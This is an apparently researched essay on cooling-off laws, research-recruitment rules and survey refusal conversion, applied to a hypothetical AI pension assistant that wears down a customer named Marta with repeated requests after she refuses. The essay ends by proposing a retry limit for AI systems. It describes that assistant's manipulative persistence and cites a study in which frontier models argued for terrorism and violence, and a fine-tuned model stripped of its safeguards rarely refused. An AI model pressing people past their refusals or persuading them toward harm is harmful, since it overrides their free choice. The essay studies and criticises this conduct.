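A buyer can't use her right to cancel if she doesn't know about it, so some laws give her longer when the seller fails to tell her. The European Union's *Directive 2011/83/EU* (2011) adds 12 months to the usual 14 days if the trader gives no notice. If the trader gives notice late, she has 14 days from then. According to the Queensland Law Handbook, Australian buyers get six months if the seller never gives written notice of the right, and three months if the seller refused to leave when asked. The American rule treats missing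 notice as an unfair practice but doesn't extend the three days.

| | US | EU, most goods and services | EU, financial services | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to cancel | Three business days | 14 days; member states may allow 30 after unsolicited home visits | 14 days, or 30 for personal pensions | Ten business days |
| Sales covered | In person, away from the seller's premises | At a distance, or away from the seller's premises | At a distance | Uninvited, in person or by telephone |
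| Minimum price | $25 at home, $130 elsewhere | None at a distance; member states may exempt other sales up to €50 | None | Over A$100 |
| Some exceptions | Real estate, insurance, many securities | Custom-made goods, completed services | Products whose price moves with the market | Sales the buyer invited |

In the main recent change, the European Union (2023) extended the 2011 directive's system to financial services sold at a distance and required a withdrawal button for contracts made through a website or app. The customer clicks "withdraw from contract here" and then confirms. The preamble to *Directive (EU) 2023/2673* says that leaving a contract should be as easy as entering it. The button has been mandatory since 19 June 2026, according to Mondaq's *New EU rules on withdrawing from online contracts*, although Lexgo's *New mandatory withdrawal button for B2C webshops* reported that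 month that Belgium had not yet written it into national law.

### Could Marta cancel?

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission's Cooling-Off Rule probably doesn't let a person cancel a purchase that an AI persuaded them to make. The rule covers sales that a seller or representative "personally solicits", and it is doubtful that software does that. It also excludes sales made entirely by mail or telephone, and securities sold by a registered broker-dealer.

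Australian law wouldn't help Marta much either, because it covers sales negotiated face to face or by telephone. WEstjustice explains that direct mail is excluded because the customer doesn't face a hard sell. Marta's assistant also contacts her in writing, but it answers every objection as a salesman would. If it telephoned her instead, the company might be breaking a different law, because uninvited phone sales of financial products are generally illegal, according to the ACCC's *Other rules that salespeople must follow*.

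In variant C, where Marta had asked the assistant to challenge her decisions, an Australian court would also have to decide whether she had invited the sale. An invitation to discuss one product doesn't count as an invitation to sell another. The American rule applies even when the buyer invited the seller.

European law allows 30 days to withdraw from a personal pension contract, which would be much better for Marta, but her managed fund may well be excluded. The directive excludes services whose price depends on market movements during the withdrawal period, and it lists units in collective investment funds as an example. This is sensible, because if she could wait 30 days and cancel only if the fund had fallen, the company would bear her losses while she kept any gains.

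The company could also argue that she hasn't made a new contract. When a customer has an existing agreement, the right to withdraw covers only that first agreement and not later "operations" under it. The preamble's example is opening a bank account and then making deposits. But under the preamble, adding a new element to the agreement counts as an additional contract, which seems to describe the managed fund better.

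Even if Marta has the right to withdraw, she loses it if she expressly asks the company to complete the transfer straight away and both sides then fully perform the contract. An assistant that persuaded her to agree to the transfer could probably persuade her to make that request too.

### The man in the living room

These rules fit Marta badly partly because legislators wrote the early ones with door-to-door salesmen in mind. Britain passed a cooling-off law in 1964, and Michigan followed in 1965. At American hearings in 1971, Christian White testified that a magazine salesman had come to his home in Philadelphia. White refused twice, and each time the man started his pitch over. White finally agreed to get him out of the house. When he tried to cancel, he found that the address on the contract was false.

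White's story is close to variant A, where the same argument is repeated, and variant D, where the person says yes only to end the conversation. Sovern (2014), in *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods*, collected much similar testimony. Witnesses pointed out that a customer can walk out of a shop but not her own living room, and that polite people are embarrassed to tell a visitor to leave. They also wanted buyers to have a chance to compare prices.

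The main theory was that the pressure would fade once the salesman left. One legal scholar called this "decompression" and thought it would happen so soon that buyers wouldn't need long to cancel. Senator Frank Moss hoped the right to cancel would also change how salesmen behaved, since there is little point in rushing someone into a purchase that she can cancel after thinking about it.

More recent writers have added other reasons. Hoeppner's *The unintended consequence of doorstep consumer protection* (2012) describes the right as protection against sellers with superior skill and knowledge, a version of the capability gap. *Cooling off periods in franchise contracts* (2017) argues that these laws have lasted because people kept finding new justifications for them, not because they solved the original problem.

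### Why hardly anyone cancels

In 2010, Sovern's research assistants telephoned American businesses that had to offer a three-day right to cancel, most of them home-improvement contractors. Of the 155 that said they gave customers written notice, 35% said nobody ever cancelled and 29% said fewer than 1% did. Two surveys from 1981 had similar results. In one, no respondent who had bought from a door-to-door seller or at a similar sale had used the right. In the other, direct-selling executives reported that customers had cancelled about 0.3% of contracts within three days.

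One innocent explanation is that the buyers were satisfied. Few of those in the 1981 consumer survey seem to have been dissatisfied within three days, and about four in five hadn't received their purchase by then. But this doesn't explain why dissatisfied customers don't cancel. Michigan's consumer council reported that only seven of 68 people who complained to it about door-to-door sales had tried to cancel in time.

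Embarrassment may explain some of the silence. In the 1981 survey, 27% of dissatisfied customers who had done nothing said they didn't want to offend the salesperson, and another 19% said acting was too much trouble. These percentages come from fewer than 30 people, so they show that such motives exist but not how common they are. Marta might find it easier to disappoint a program than a salesperson, as the borrowers who broke their promises to an AI debt collector apparently did.

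Inertia is probably more important. In one experiment that Sovern cites, researchers randomly gave people a mug or a chocolate bar, and about nine in ten refused to swap. People also tend to defend decisions they have made. Paul Harrison, who studied in-home sales of educational software in Australia, found that buyers were very unlikely to cancel within ten days. In the Consumer Action Law Centre's *Cooling-off periods for consumers don’t work*, he attributes this partly to ego, because people don't like to admit a mistake.

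Some customers may not know they can cancel. In Sovern's survey, 53% of the businesses that gave only written notice said nobody ever cancelled, compared with 27% of those that also mentioned the right to cancel aloud. Sovern suggests that hearing about the right from the seller makes cancelling seem acceptable. The sellers chose whether to mention it, though, so those who did may have differed in other ways.

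A more serious weakness of the survey is that only about one in nine of the businesses agreed to answer questions, and those that use high-pressure tactics were probably less willing to talk. In a 2024 interview with Marketplace, Sovern acknowledged that buyers might rarely cancel because sellers now offer better deals. He had found this hard to believe in his earlier article, because cancellations that almost never happen are unlikely to deter anyone.

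A company can't treat a customer's failure to cancel as proof that she endorses her purchase. In the 1981 consumer survey, neither satisfied nor dissatisfied customers used their right to cancel, so a seller couldn't tell from a kept purchase whether the customer was satisfied. If Marta lets 14 days pass, that is similarly weak evidence that she wants the fund.

The right to cancel can even help a seller get the original yes. The New Daily's *‘Telemarketers are using cooling-off periods against us’* (2016) describes research by Harrison in which test subjects almost never cancelled, while sellers used the promise of a cooling-off period to close the sale. "You can always change your mind" is true, so an assistant that never lies could say it to Marta, who would probably overestimate how likely she was to do so.

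### Waiting first or cancelling later

A right to cancel lets a yes take effect and leaves it to the person to undo it. A law could instead make everyone wait before the yes takes effect. Congress nearly chose a waiting period in 1968, when the House of Representatives voted to make lenders disclose their terms at least three days before a borrower pledged her home. Negotiators from the House and Senate replaced the wait with a right to cancel within three days afterwards, and they didn't explain why in their report.

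Waiting before acting is much safer when the act can't be undone. A company can refund the price of a vacuum cleaner, but it can't make a buyer forget the medical history that a patient agreed to sell. Marta's transfer falls between the two because the company can return her money but may have sold her old investments at a bad time.

For the same reason, waiting first would address the concern behind the European exclusion for market-priced products. If her savings stayed where they were until the wait ended, she couldn't use the delay to bet on price changes at the company's expense. The 2023 directive allows countries to require such a wait, since it doesn't override national laws that stop a contract from being carried out for a certain time.

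A cooling-off period still favors the seller if a customer who does nothing is bound by the deal. Law Handbook SA explains that in Australia the supplier must not supply goods or services during the cooling-off period, but a buyer who wants to cancel still has to act. For doing nothing to count as refusal, the law has to require a second yes. A model American statute of 1970 did this for sales away from the seller's premises, where the buyer owed nothing until she confirmed the purchase in writing. EU member states may adopt a similar rule for telephone sales, and WEstjustice wants Australia to try an "opt-in" version for unsolicited selling.

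An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose 100 customers have agreed to move their savings, half because they were convinced and half because they were worn down. If they have a right to cancel, and one in ten of the worn-down customers and none of the convinced ones use it, the company makes 95 transfers, 45 of them unwanted. If the company instead needs a second yes, and 80% of the convinced customers and 20% of the worn-down ones give it, the company makes 50 transfers, ten of them unwanted.

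Requiring a second yes also has a drawback, because ten convinced customers never get round to confirming. That matters little if they can confirm a month later, but it could matter a lot if the offer was a medical treatment or a discount about to expire.

People also resent waiting for something they are sure they want. A 1974 law made American home buyers wait at least 12 days between receiving certain disclosures and completing the purchase. Angry buyers surrounded Senator William Proxmire at a Green Bay Packers football game and chanted "down with RESPA", the law's initials. Congress later changed the rule. But those buyers had already chosen a house and were anxious to move in. A wait is easier to justify for someone who has just agreed to something after refusing it seven times.

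### When the persuader doesn't leave

The decompression theory fits cases of pressure better than cases of persuasion. If Marta said yes only to make the messages stop, her reason disappears when they stop, and a few quiet days might be enough for her to notice. If one of the arguments convinced her, she will probably still be convinced when a three-day period ends, since the effect of a conversation with an AI seems to fade over weeks or months. Fourteen days may also be too short, and the 30 days that Europe allows for pensions would let more of the effect wear off.

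That isn't necessarily a fault in the shorter periods, because if Marta was convinced, her yes was valid anyway. The reason to give her longer is that people should be able to reconsider a large decision.

The bigger difficulty for a worn-down Marta is that cancelling means refusing again. White's salesman had left the house by the time White tried to cancel. Marta's assistant will still be there when she checks her next payment, and if the company is allowed to ask again, cancelling puts her back in the situation she said yes to get out of. She needs to know that cancelling won't restart the requests, and a right to cancel doesn't guarantee that by itself.

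The assistant could also keep talking during the cooling-off period. It might congratulate her, send good news about the fund, or ask what is worrying her if she seems to hesitate. Each message could renew an effect that would otherwise have faded. The EU's withdrawal provisions don't require a seller to stay silent, although the 2023 directive tells member states to stop financial firms from designing websites and apps that distort people's choices.

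The withdrawal button helps here because Marta can leave the contract without discussing it with the assistant. Her right to ask for a human before she signs is less useful, because that person works for the company too. The directive also requires some firms to remind a customer, between one and seven days after the contract, of the right to withdraw, but only if the customer received the required information less than a day before agreeing. Marta's assistant had told her about the fees and risks weeks earlier, so if it had also covered the other required details, the company wouldn't have to remind her.

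## Inviting people into research: how often one may ask

People who join a medical study in the United States have a stronger right to back out than cooling-off laws give customers. They can leave at any time without penalty, and the researchers must tell them so before they join. But research ethics also restricts how researchers may get their consent, and some hospitals don't let researchers repeat an invitation that someone has declined.

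One reason for this strictness is that the person invited may gain nothing by agreeing. Marta's pension company can at least argue that its fund would be good for her, but researchers run a study to learn something, and participants may get only the side effects. *The Belmont Report*, a 1978 statement of principles that American ethics boards still use, describes a research participant as "in essence a volunteer", who may want to know far more about the risks than a patient who needs treatment.

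The other reason is that the person asking is often someone she trusts, such as her own doctor or professor, and researchers have badly abused such positions. In the Tuskegee study, the US Public Health Service observed untreated syphilis in poor Black men and kept effective treatment from them long after it became available. The public outcry led to the rules that American researchers now follow.

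### Undue influence without a victim in court

The Belmont Report defines coercion as an open threat of harm made intentionally to get another person to comply. It defines undue influence as an offer of an excessive or improper reward "or other overture" for the same purpose.

The US Department of Health and Human Services' *Informed Consent FAQs* gives the example of a professor who offers her psychology students extra credit for joining her study when they have no other way to earn it. This counts as undue influence in research ethics, even though she threatens nobody and a court would be unlikely to find that she had overpowered the students. She can reduce the problem by offering another way to earn the credit.

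Authority can also be enough to put pressure on people, even if nobody says or does anything improper. Patients may feel obliged to join a study because their doctor is running it, and students may feel pressure to join because the rest of the class has. A definition from the University of Washington even lists "the use of persuasion". The university presumably means persuasion that goes too far, since a literal reading would stop a researcher from explaining why her study matters. The Belmont Report says that nobody can state exactly where acceptable persuasion ends.

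Research ethics can use such a wide definition because ethics boards review recruitment plans before anyone is recruited. If a board finds a plan too pushy, it only has to send it back for changes. A court that sets aside a contract takes something from a person who may have done nothing wrong, so it requires proof.

The Common Rule, the main US regulation on research with human participants, accordingly focuses on risk. Researchers may seek consent only in circumstances that give people "sufficient opportunity to discuss and consider" the study and "minimize the possibility of coercion or undue influence", according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2019). Under a rule like this, Marta would only have to show that eight requests created a risk of undue influence that the company could easily have avoided, not that they had actually worn her down.

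The same regulation requires the consent process to begin with the key facts that help a person see why she might *or might not* want to take part. Marta's assistant, whose messages all favoured the fund, would fail that requirement at the first request.

The Common Rule also protects people who refuse "broad consent", the permission researchers sometimes seek to store identifiable data or tissue and use it in later studies. An ethics board can sometimes waive the need for consent to such uses, but not for someone who was asked for broad consent and refused. A person who refuses is therefore better protected than one who was never asked.

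### Three invitations, or one no

The Common Rule doesn't limit how many times researchers may invite someone to a study, so each institution decides. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Subject Recruitment Through Direct Invitation* allows three invitations in total by telephone, post, email and patient portal, unless its review board approves more. Researchers may send letters and emails no more than once a week. Brown University's *Policy on the Recruitment of Human Subjects Research Participants* also sets a limit of three, because people who get repeated unsolicited requests may feel harassed.

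The University of Utah IRB's *Recruitment Methods* (2026) suggests a single reminder, about seven days after an email or 14 days after a letter. Researchers must justify any further contact, "to avoid undue influence or participant burden". The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Recruitment Guidelines* set no fixed number, and its ethics board judges each study separately.

These limits matter mainly for people who haven't answered. At the Nebraska hospitals, a patient who declines may not receive another letter, email or call about that study. Under that rule, Marta would have heard from the researchers once instead of eight times, without having to tell them to stop.

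That rule probably protects people more than the cap does, since someone who doesn't want to take part could still give in at the second or third request. But the rule covers only the study that the patient declined, so a large hospital could still invite her to a dozen others.

Researchers need a record of who has refused so that they don't contact those people again by mistake. UnityPoint Health's *Human Subject Research Recruitment Guidance* tells them to destroy the screening information of people who decline, but lets them keep an identifier, such as a record number, for this purpose. A pension company could not justify deleting its customers' refusals on privacy grounds either, since one line per customer would be enough to record them.

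Researchers at Brown may not treat silence as agreement. The Medical University of South Carolina's *Recruitment of Research Participants* (2018) lets some researchers write to people and say that they will telephone unless the person objects. Silence then permits only the telephone call, and the researchers usually have to stop after three attempts.

#### Time to think

Boards also look at how quickly a person has to decide. Brown's board considers the time between the invitation, the consent discussion and the first procedure. *Appendix M-III-A-3*, archived federal guidance on gene transfer studies, reports that many boards advise people to take the consent form home and discuss it with their family or their own doctor. It adds that some people have already decided when they arrive, perhaps after travelling a long way, and that a researcher may then need to stress what the information means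 for them.

HHS suggests that boards ask whether the time and place are suitable, and whether the person may feel rushed or discouraged from seeking advice. The California court listed nearly the same warning signs in the case of the teacher who resigned, but a board looks for them before anyone has signed.

### Who should do the asking

UNC Greensboro's *IRB Recruitment Guide* (2026) says that a neutral third party should handle both the invitation and the consent if the person asking has authority over the person asked. A professor should not recruit her own students, and a supervisor should not recruit his staff.

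Privacy makes this harder to apply to doctors. In South Carolina, a doctor who leads a study may invite her own patients directly, but researchers who don't treat a patient may not contact him without his permission. Few people want a call from a stranger who knows their diagnosis. An invitation from the doctor better protects the patient's privacy, since she has already seen his records, but his choice is more likely to be voluntary if the invitation comes from someone he finds easy to refuse.

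Under Utah's compromise, research staff in a clinic may approach a patient only after his doctor has told him that they would like to talk to him and he has agreed. The doctor asks only for that conversation, and someone else asks for consent. The patient can decline the conversation without having to tell his doctor that he won't join her study.

Boards haven't always taken the doctor's double role seriously. American Medical News (2009) reported on a survey of their policies. Only 22% of the policies mentioned recruiting one's own patients as a conflict of interest, and 14% called it potentially coercive. The figures are old, and some boards may have dealt with the problem case by case.

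Brown also forbids bonuses that depend on how quickly people enrol, and allows only commercial recruiters with no relationship to participants to take a fee for referring them. Marta's assistant looks after her pension, so she has reason to rely on it, but it also recruits customers for the fund. These rules try to keep those two roles separate. If the company trains the assistant to maximise sales, that is much like paying a recruiter a bonus for each sale.

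### Calling back people who said no

Survey researchers are more relaxed about refusal. Many practise *refusal conversion*, going back to people who declined and trying to change their minds. A task force on the subject from the American Association for Public Opinion Research reported that in telephone surveys, typically 10 to 30% of the people who are asked again agree to take part (AAPOR, 2014).

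Interviewers first sort refusals into "hard" and "soft". A hard refusal, such as "never call me again", should be treated by researchers as final. A soft refusal gives a reason that may pass, such as being too busy or feeding a baby. The two can be difficult to tell apart, partly because people who mean no often say "not now" to be polite. Some organisations also count it as a soft refusal when people hang up without a word, since they may have thought the caller was selling something. These hang-ups can make up more than half of all telephone refusals.

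In *Evaluating the immediate and longer term impact of a refusal conversion strategy*, Calderwood, Plewis and colleagues (2016) tested refusal conversion on families in Britain's Millennium Cohort Study, which follows children born around 2000. They randomly assigned about half of the 1,660 households that had refused to a second approach. After the researchers excluded hard refusals and a few other cases, interviewers went back to 610 households. They got at least one interview from 139, which was 22.8% of the households they went back to and 17.3% of all those assigned to a second approach.

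The success of repeat requests varies a good deal. The Swiss Household Panel interviews the same households every year. *Refusal conversion* (Voorpostel, 2019) reports that the share of re-approached households that completed its household questionnaire ranged from 19% to 61% between 2005 and 2015. Most of those households already knew the survey, so the figures are a poor guide to how strangers would respond.

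#### What changes their minds?

There is some evidence that better arguments on the second attempt do not explain these conversions. Calderwood and colleagues also tried a leaflet that answered the usual reasons for refusing, and it made no difference. AAPOR describes a study in which letters tailored to the person did worse than a general appeal to community spirit. In another, interviewers who listened to a recording of the original refusal before calling back were, if anything, less successful.

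Other studies do suggest that the best interviewers adapt to each person, so tailoring may help when a skilled interviewer does it live. But much of the success probably comes from calling at a better moment or reaching someone else in the household. In one set of American surveys, callbacks worked worst within the first six days and best after one to two and a half weeks. A randomised test in California found hardly any difference between waiting one, two or three weeks.

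A less comfortable explanation is that people get tired of refusing. AAPOR cites a theory that repeated postal reminders work partly by making people feel guilty or decide that answering is easier than continuing to ignore the letters. Someone who answers for that reason is in Marta's position in variant D.

#### The case for calling back

The best argument for refusal conversion is that it makes surveys more accurate. Suppose researchers sample 1,000 people to find out how common loneliness is. Of the 800 who answer, 160 (20%) are lonely. Of the 200 who refuse, 80 (40%) are lonely, so the true figure is 24%. If the researchers persuade 50 of the refusers to answer, and those 50 are typical of the rest, the estimate rises from 20% to about 21%. But if the 50 resemble the people who had already answered, the estimate stays at 20% despite the extra calls.

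The evidence on asking people again after they refuse is mixed. Calderwood and colleagues found that a second request modestly reduced bias in several important measures, though by the next round of the study it had not increased the overall number of participants. Voorpostel sees no strong evidence that persuading refusers to take part makes samples more representative. Those who are persuaded also skip more questions.

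A second argument is that a refusal can be as badly informed as a yes. A person who hung up before hearing what a survey was about hasn't really decided against it. The British study *When "no" might not quite mean "no"* calls for "informed and meaningful non-consent". Its researchers got permission for family doctors to approach people who had already refused a health survey, on condition that they asked only a few essential questions and that the letter said they respected the earlier decision.

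Defenders also say that reluctant people generally don't feel harassed by a second request and that many of them then agree to take part. How people feel is relevant, but the number who agree is much weaker evidence, because it would also be high if people found it awkward to refuse twice.

AAPOR's task force concluded that one further attempt after a soft refusal is acceptable, but advised against going back to people who refuse again. When it is unclear whether a refusal was hard or soft, it is better to leave the person alone. The task force also thought it may be right to treat a refusal as final once the person has heard what the study is for. By that standard, Marta's first no was final, because she already knew about the fees, the risks and the company's interest.

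Some researchers have decided not to call people back even once after they decline. *Recruitment using mobile telephones in an Irish general population sexual health survey* reports that interviewers told people who had declined that they would contact them only once more, and never if they had asked to be left alone. Halfway through the survey, the team stopped making these calls to mobile phones to spare people the burden.

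Software has made it easier to ask again after a refusal. *An Automated Refusal Conversion Strategy for Web Surveys* (Lewis, Gorsak and Yount, 2019) describes an experiment with US federal employees who wanted to stop getting reminders about a staff survey. Before the system took them off the list, it asked for their main reason for not taking part. The question may be harmless, but the answer is also what an adaptive persuader would need to tailor its next attempt.

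### When a patient refuses treatment

If Marta refused an operation she needed, most people would expect her doctor to raise it again. A doctor who dropped the subject after one refusal might even seem negligent. It is also hard to blame the chatbots that kept recommending help to users with suicidal thoughts. So why may a doctor keep asking when a researcher may not?

The patient's possible benefit is only part of the answer for a competent adult, since a good result doesn't make a yes valid. The Belmont Report gives benefit some weight in a related case, where a person can't consent for herself. Under the report, researchers should respect her objections unless the study offers a treatment she can't get elsewhere.

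Benefit can still matter indirectly. Under Dougherty's Complaint Principle, pressure invalidates a yes only if the person has a legitimate complaint about it. A patient has little to complain about when her doctor asks again, because the doctor has a duty to look after her and needs to know that she isn't refusing out of misunderstanding. A researcher who sends a fourth invitation to the same trial has no comparable excuse. Even if the patient and the volunteer are equally tired of being asked, only the volunteer's yes would be invalid.

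It also matters whether someone else could say yes instead. A drug trial that needs 300 people with diabetes can invite another patient if one refuses, but nobody can have Marta's operation for her. Survey researchers can't easily substitute people either, because they choose their sample at random, and replacing everyone who refuses with someone more willing would bring back the bias they are trying to avoid. They also usually ask for less than a drug trial does, which makes a single callback easier to defend.

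Marta's pension company is in a weaker position than any of them. It can say that the fund would benefit her, but it profits from the sale, and any other customer's savings would serve it just as well.

The doctor's persistence has limits too. He may explain the operation again, ask what worries the patient, and come back when her condition changes. Once she has shown that she understands and still refuses, another visit is much less likely to help her. If the treatment is part of the doctor's own trial, she can't easily tell whether he is asking for her sake or the study's, which is why review boards want someone else to ask.

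### Should an AI ask for consent?

Bard (2023) argues in *AI's Ability to Manipulate Decision Making Requires a Moratorium on Its Use* that the US should ban persuasive AI from obtaining consent to medical research until people know how to control it. Bard's main argument is that ethics boards must approve in advance everything that researchers show to possible participants, but a persuasive AI changes what it shows to suit each person, so the board has no fixed text to approve.

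Bard gives the example of an avatar with the face and voice of whoever the person being recruited would find most convincing, perhaps a famous scientist or a film star. It might also copy the person's own way of speaking. No board would let a human recruiter do this. Drug companies would be tempted to use such a tool because finding participants is a major bottleneck in testing new drugs, and an approved drug can be worth a fortune.

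The worry about such avatars is a good reason to ban them. The argument about advance review is less convincing, because human recruiters also say things that no board has read. HHS expects researchers to deal with each person's questions individually. A board can approve a recruiter's script and training. It could likewise approve an AI system's instructions, test the system on simulated participants and read its logs afterwards, whereas it has no log of a doctor's private conversations.

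Still, one flawed AI system could talk to every candidate for a trial, while a bad human recruiter affects only the people she meets. Boards must also generally approve changes to the consent process before researchers use them, which is difficult if a supplier keeps updating the model. Bard's fear that AI would be very persuasive seems more justified now than in 2023, because recent models have easily beaten professional persuaders.

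#### The case for a better explainer

A retired nurse and someone who has never set foot in a laboratory get the same consent form. The Belmont Report asks researchers to fit their explanation to each person's abilities and says that it may sometimes be suitable to test whether she has understood. Busy staff may find that hard. An AI system could explain a paragraph five different ways, at any hour, to someone who would be embarrassed to ask her doctor a third time. She might also find it easier to say no to the AI than to her doctor.

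It is difficult to make a system that explains without persuading. The Belmont Report warns that people choose badly when information reaches them too fast or in a disorganised way, and speed and volume gave AI models their advantage over champion debaters. Telling the system to stay neutral may not be enough, since AI models can shift people's opinions even when they aren't told to persuade.

Some current university rules would already constrain such a system. At UNC Greensboro, anyone who makes the first contact must be listed as study staff, be trained in research with human participants, and know the study well enough to answer questions. A language model might meet the last requirement, but it can't take responsibility as a member of staff, so a named person would have to be responsible for what it told people. At Utah, researchers who recruit by text message must tell the board when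 and how often they will write, what they will say, and how people can opt out. It would be reasonable to require at least as much for a chatbot that can reply.

Researchers could test whether an AI explainer informs people or persuades them to join a study by randomly giving some candidates the consent form alone and others the form plus the AI. Someone outside the study team would then test what each group had understood. If the AI explains well, its group should understand more, and some of them should turn the study down because of what they learned. If more of them join without understanding the study any better, the AI is probably persuading them.

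## Limits on persistence and retries for AI systems

No outside board reviewed the plan for Marta's assistant, as one would have reviewed a research recruiter's plan. But governments and AI developers have written rules about how AI systems may influence people, and some might have applied to the assistant. Would any of them have required it to stop before the eighth request?

### What the EU bans

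Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans certain uses of AI outright, including some kinds of manipulation. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the first proposal covered only "subliminal techniques", and amendments from the European Parliament led to a wider ban. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* divide it into four conditions, all of which have to hold:

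1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
4. The result is significant harm to someone, or a reasonable likelihood of it.

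Marta's case meets the first condition, but the second is doubtful. The Commission describes manipulative techniques as ones that undermine a person's free choice, typically by exploiting biases, weaknesses or circumstances that make them easier to influence. Wearing someone down might qualify. The company couldn't defend itself by saying that Marta knew what the assistant was doing, because the ban covers techniques that people notice but can't resist. It also couldn't argue that nobody there meant to manipulate her, because the Commission accepts that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training.

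However, the ban doesn't cover "lawful persuasion", which is open about its aims and gives people accurate information they can evaluate for themselves. Most of the assistant's messages fit that description when read one at a time. The Commission also wants the bans in Article 5 interpreted narrowly, because they carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

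The fourth condition is probably the hardest for Marta to meet, because an ordinary fund may do her little harm. The Commission suggests that short-term, reversible effects may be less significant unless they happen often. A related ban protects people whose age makes them vulnerable. The Commission gives the example of a system that exploits older people's cognitive weaknesses to sell them deceptive investments, but Marta is fully competent and the fund is genuine.

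None of the four conditions limits the number of requests. An assistant could ask Marta a hundred times and stay within Article 5, as long as it either didn't manipulate her or wasn't likely to do her significant harm. The Act leaves European consumer law in force, so the ban on "persistent and unwanted solicitations" still fits her complaint better.

Another of the Commission's examples is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to quit smoking. The Commission places it outside the ban because the health benefits outweigh the temporary discomfort. Basing the ban on harm may be sensible for a law with such heavy fines, but a good result doesn't make a person's yes valid. A company that manipulated its customers into investing in an excellent fund could comply with Article 5 and still lack valid permission to move their money.

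As passed in 2025, California's and New York's laws on companion chatbots do not limit how often an app may repeat a request, for example to someone who has just said goodbye. The laws deal mainly with other dangers. They require operators to remind users in some circumstances that they are talking to software, and to have a plan for users who mention suicide.

### What developers ask of their models

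OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how its models should behave. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec* records that the first version, from 2024, included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind". Taken literally, that would have stopped Marta's assistant from arguing even once. But it was only a default, and a later version, quoted in OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, replaced it with softer language about not "steering users with an agenda".

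OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) makes a firmer commitment that the company won't allow anyone to use its models for manipulation or "for undermining human autonomy". Within those limits, instructions from a developer (a business that builds on the model) outrank the user's. Suppose Marta's pension company had built its assistant on an OpenAI model and told it to keep bringing up the fund. If she told it to stop, the company's instruction would take precedence unless a higher rule protected her. OpenAI gives developers this latitude partly because it expects developers who restrict their users too much to lose out to competitors. But Marta can't change her pension provider as easily as she could change a chat app, so competition gives her little protection.

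On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including human agency (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes human agency as strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves". According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the red lines haven't changed and the order of authority is much the same.

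A passage that Mowshowitz quotes from the new Spec addresses a problem close to Marta's. A model may point out something the user has overlooked and help them reflect, for instance before they send an angry email. But it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they might eventually decide as a decision they have already made. An operator that keeps asking Marta because it predicts she will agree is making a similar mistake. The passage doesn't specify how often a model may raise the same point after the user has dismissed it.

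Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, also forbids manipulation, including when a business asks for it. It adds that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. Marta's assistant would pass this test because it had disclosed its aims. The constitution doesn't cap retries either. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character with OpenAI's emphasis on rules, and a considerate model might know when to stop without a cap. In the study of users with suicidal thoughts, Claude Opus 5.5 usually did stop after one refusal, though perhaps it should have persisted in that situation.

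### Will a model refuse to persuade?

A developer's guidelines protect people only if its models follow them. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025), from the safety organisation FAR.AI, tested whether models would try to persuade someone of something harmful. The researchers told a model to argue for one of 600 claims, which ranged from "Cake is better than pie" to advice to abduct people for ransom. A second model played a user with their own opinion, and a third judged whether each message was an attempt to persuade.

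Many of the models complied. Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to persuade the simulated user to join ISIS, and GPT-4o-mini argued for attacking strangers in a crowd with a wrench. Claude 4 Opus, one of the more cautious models, still tried to persuade the user in about 30% of cases on the worst topics. GPT-4o refused on 10 to 40% of the clearly harmful topics. After the researchers fine-tuned it to bypass its safeguards, it almost never refused.

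These results date from August 2025, and developers have released several generations of models since. Google began working on the problem after hearing about the findings, and a later version of Gemini 2.5 argued for extreme claims at least 50 percentage points less often.

The finding most relevant to Marta is that every model tried to persuade people on harmless topics. An ordinary investment fund is harmless, so a model that refuses to recruit terrorists will still try to sell her the fund. The test also doesn't measure persistence, but a variant could do so by having the simulated user refuse outright and counting how many more times the model tries.

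### A proposed limit

People who keep asking for something usually stop eventually because it gets embarrassing. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) points out that language models don't face the social, emotional or reputational consequences that restrain people, so they could keep arguing after a person would have stopped. A limit on retries could restrain them instead.

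The proposal below would apply whenever an *operator* (the company or other body that runs an AI system) uses the system to get someone's permission or agreement. Each part adapts an existing rule for human askers, but nobody has tested the parts together, and most of the numbers are judgment calls.

#### Requests and refusals

A request is any message meant to get a yes to a particular proposal. Two requests are the same if they seek the same permission, even if they come with different arguments. The rules on data prompts, which cover repeated requests "for the same purpose", use a similar test.

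A refusal is any answer that declines the request, including "not now". The person doesn't have to tell the operator to go away, although most rules for doorstep sellers would require her to. If an answer is unclear, such as Marta's remark that she is afraid of a crash, the assistant may ask once, "Would you like to hear more about that, or shall I leave it?" Anything short of a clear wish to hear more counts as a refusal. Survey researchers similarly advise leaving someone alone when they can't tell how firm a refusal was.

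An unanswered message counts toward the limit on requests, even though silence isn't a refusal. The hospital rules that cap invitations to a study count unanswered messages the same way.

#### How many retries, and when

The operator may retry once, for two requests in all. The survey researchers' task force set the same limit. The made-up figures for Marta's fund also give it some support, because in them a first yes was reliable evidence of wanting the fund only if it came by the second request. Real rates might justify three retries or none, so this is one of the numbers to revise when better evidence exists.

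The operator has to wait 30 days before the retry if the matter is small, as an Australian doorstep seller does, or six months if it is large, as in the original European proposal on cookie banners. The seven days that American debt collectors must wait after a conversation would be too short here, because the effect of a conversation with an AI can last for weeks. A retry that soon might add to that effect before the person has had a chance to think without it.

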